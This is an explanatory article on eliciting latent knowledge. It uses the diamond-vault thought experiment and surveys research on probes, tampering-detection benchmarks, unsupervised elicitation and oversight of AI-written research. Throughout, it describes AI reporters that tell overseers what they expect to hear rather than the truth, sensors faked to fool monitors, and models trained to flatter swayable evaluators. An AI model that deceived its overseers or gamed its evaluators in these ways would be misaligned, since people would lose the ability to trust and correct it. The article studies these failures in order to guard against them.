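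A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond but leave a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place. The footage would look perfect, so the plan would score well. More cameras would stop simple tricks, but Christiano and colleagues don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

To predict this footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the screen somewhere in its calculations. Such information is called the model's latent knowledge. More ratings could not have resolved the ambiguity in the CUDA log, but here the model already contains the missing fact.

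### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it will also be honest in complicated ones.

At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has represented about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains a diamond. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage.

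| What happens | Camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | Crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief fakes the camera feed perfectly and takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

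Training uses cases like the first three. Both reporters match every label on these cases, so ten thousand more would not distinguish them. They differ only on the last case, where the human label matches the wrong reporter's answer. Other labeling mistakes have the same effect. If people mislabel five cases in 1,000, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 995.

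### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues worked through possible solutions as a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other looks for any plausible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. A single counterexample is enough to reject the method, even if the situation is unlikely.

Several proposals aim to improve the labels. In one, a person runs the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the footage. This person knows which trick they used, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer will get some answers wrong. But training could then produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough viewer. If a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software, this reporter would check for all 100 and still miss a trick that relied on physics no person understands.

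Having AI assistants teach people the physics could fail even if the assistants are honest, because training may give a predictor knowledge with far fewer resources than research would need to turn that knowledge into explanations. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train. With fixed resources, the predictor could therefore know things that people with assistants do not, and a reporter that imitates those people would pass training.

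Other proposals keep the labels and add a penalty for some feature of the human simulator:

training loss = error on the labels + λ × penalty

Since the two reporters have the same error, the choice between them depends on the penalty. One possible penalty is on complexity. A human simulator needs a model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor. It could be short if the predictor represents the vault as solid objects, and very long if it represents atoms or fields. Once the dictionary is larger than the model of human reasoning, the penalty favors the human simulator.

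Another version penalizes reporters that depend on late steps in the predictor's calculation. The predictor may compute that the thief takes the diamond before it computes what the final footage looks like, so an honest reporter could answer from earlier steps. This fails if the thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond and decides later whether to steal it. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond is still there, so the penalty favors the dishonest reporter.

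Developers could also check the reporter's answers for consistency. If two break-ins were nearly identical but the tampering was visible in only one, a reporter that mentioned tampering only in that one would look suspicious. But a dishonest reporter could learn to give answers that pass every consistency check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a false but consistent story always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. They are less sure that such a story would be easy to find, and they call their argument "very far from watertight".

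ARC later held a public contest for solutions. *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers differ between two worlds with identical footage, one with the diamond and one without. A human simulator would give the same answer in both. But a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant hidden detail.

In 2021, Christiano gave about even odds that a solution for the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

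### Probes on models trained to make mistakes

A probe trained on easy questions is a simple version of a reporter. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes would find the truth or copy what a model was about to output. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, and trained each of the resulting 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob. For problems involving addition, for instance, the mistake was to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

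The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, with 0.5 for guessing. The best method averaged 0.79. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method therefore recovered about three-quarters of the possible improvement:

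(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

So the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, and probes could often find it, though some probes on later layers followed the model's output instead. An anomaly detector given only Alice's easy questions could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

These results make the direct translator seem more natural than it does in the thought experiment. But the researchers had trained each model on both the correct answers and one simple mistake, using a name to switch between them. In the 2024 study of misleading programs, the probe may have failed because the model itself could not tell that its outputs were wrong.

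Newer methods examine more of what happens inside a model. *MechELK* (2026) combines several ways of finding and testing internal features, and it identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a separate decoder to interpret activations, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026), which instead trains an alternate persona within the model itself. A decoder or persona that learns only from answers people can check could, like the reporter in the vault, learn to give the answer a person would expect.

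### Sensors that a program can falsify

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list containing a diamond object, and the other characters' code can change it. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in its description. In one program, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. Other code has already made the shine and description checks pass, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there.

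The researchers gave a model trusted programs, in which nobody tampered successfully, and untrusted ones, in which the measurements might be false. They had to tell real diamonds from faked ones without any correct labels for the untrusted programs. One method used programs whose measurements disagreed, which suggests that someone tried to tamper and failed. The researchers trained a probe to detect what those programs had in common, then used it to check for the same signs in programs whose measurements all agreed.

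On the vault programs, four methods did better than simple baselines such as training only on trusted cases. The study also included rewritten texts, ordinary functions with incomplete tests, and stories about an AI that deceives auditors. Methods designed to detect signs of tampering helped with the texts and stories but did not reach the accuracy possible with correct labels. On the functions, which are closest to real code review, the simple baselines did better than most of the elaborate methods. Wrong functions that pass their tests don't leave behind failed attempts at tampering, so a probe had less to detect.

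### From questions people can check to questions they cannot

Training on checkable cases often works better than one would expect from the thought experiment. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, using 69 such pairs. A model trained to judge Python programs was 84% accurate on questions about US history.

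Some of the pairs were designed to show what the reward models had learned. In one test, the instruction says not to answer in capital letters, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often scored the answer in capitals higher, apparently because they had learned to reward what a typical person on the internet would write. The best training method performed close to chance or worse on six of the 15 hardest pairs. Larger models did better when the tasks were merely different, but on average they did no better when a test was designed to expose a wrong rule.

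Another option is to use no human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model search for its own set of labels D that maximizes

α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is high when the model can predict each label from the others, I(D) counts contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same math problem as correct, and α balances the two. The method matched training on correct labels in tests of math and common misconceptions. It reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. The researchers also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels.

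The method finds whatever concept best organizes the examples for the model, which may not be the intended one. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. In the vault thought experiment, "what a person would conclude" is also a coherent concept, so agreement among labels would not rule out the human simulator.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another feature stands out more than truth. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one of two answers to a math problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Most methods also sorted political claims by leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the claims were true.

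They also trained methods to recognize malicious computer commands using examples that were 99% or entirely safe, as would be likely in practice. The only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a probe trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. The higher score is encouraging because it suggests that a sense of "true" learned from numbers could carry over to malicious code. But without correct labels for the malicious cases, a developer could not have told which of the two results they had.

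In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model how good its evaluator was. The model judged users' answers to one-digit addition problems, and each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, using a score s between 0.5 and 1.5. Rejecting a wrong answer earned one point and accepting it earned s, so flattering the user earned more when s was above 1. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, which the model had never encountered. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions, although in three of the nine training runs the model failed to learn the distinction.

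This is a promising way to use imperfect feedback, but the test was easier than the vault problem. Whenever s was below 1, honesty already earned more reward, so the model had seen examples of what a stricter evaluator would reward. In the vault problem, nobody can provide such examples because no evaluator can notice perfect tampering.

### ARC's current research

After the 2021 report, ARC tried to detect when a prediction has unusual causes. The approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was meant to distinguish footage that looks good because the diamond is there from footage that looks good because someone tampered with the camera. It would not require a reporter that can put the predictor's knowledge into words. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an account by one of ARC's researchers, nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture,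 and work on it is now mostly on hold.

ARC now wants to estimate, without waiting for an example, how often a model would do something catastrophic. Its work centers on the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for any type of network, some method can estimate average behavior from the computation itself at least as accurately as running typical networks of that type on random inputs would. Such an estimate must not assume that untested cases resemble tested ones.

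In the account's example from number theory, each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If the scores of 1,000 numbers add up to 40, ordinary sampling gives 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes the other numbers are similar. ARC's approach assumes the other scores average zero unless there is a reason to expect otherwise, and gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Assuming that untested cases are similar to tested ones would be dangerous with a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

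ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because the estimate must also reflect the structure that training adds. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms, since most cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis would reveal how it works. According to the account, ARC does not yet fully understand even one nontrivial problem of this kind, so the research is still far from producing a tool for a real vault.

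### Whether the worst case matters

Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the worst case because a method that works for AI at human level might fail soon afterward, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also describe two more hopeful views. Training may normally produce honest reporting, or people may be able to rely on weaker systems, whose work they can break into checkable pieces, until those systems help find a better solution. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor writes that the problem made sense philosophically but was difficult to translate into experiments on current models.

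*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that reviewers can miss errors even without a perfect deception. It considers AI agents that do safety research and are not trying to sabotage it. Some of this research, such as judging whether an experiment on a small model is relevant to a larger one, has no clear standard of success. When people's judgment on these questions is systematically flawed, training agents on their approval leaves errors concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

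Suppose a model's reports contain 80 easy errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They find 74 of the 100. If training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 8 easy and 18 subtle ones remain, and reviewers now find only about 9 of the 26. The number they miss still falls, from 26 to about 17, so the larger share of subtle errors does not by itself make the reports worse. It becomes dangerous if people trust the reports more because reviewers find so few errors, or if training creates new errors that reviewers approve, as it seems to have done with the dense programs.

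Bowkis and colleagues add that errors can be correlated. If ten studies each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they could all be wrong together 20% of the time. AI-written research may be especially prone to this because the agents that write it share weights and training data.

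The same arithmetic supports using partial tools. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can help without being better than a person, as long as it makes different mistakes. The side camera in the robot-hand example helps in the same way. If reviewers miss 20% of bad outputs and a probe independently misses 20%, together they miss only 4%.

Good generalization could also be enough, even without a solution for every possible case. Bowkis and colleagues consider generalization one of the two leading approaches, along with scalable oversight, but note that developers cannot measure it directly on tasks whose results they cannot judge. They suggest testing whether an oversight method helps non-experts reach the right answer on tasks that only experts can judge. The diamond has a definite location that the predictor represents, so an honest reporter would settle where it is. But when the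 question is whether a safety experiment is relevant, the model may not know the answer either.
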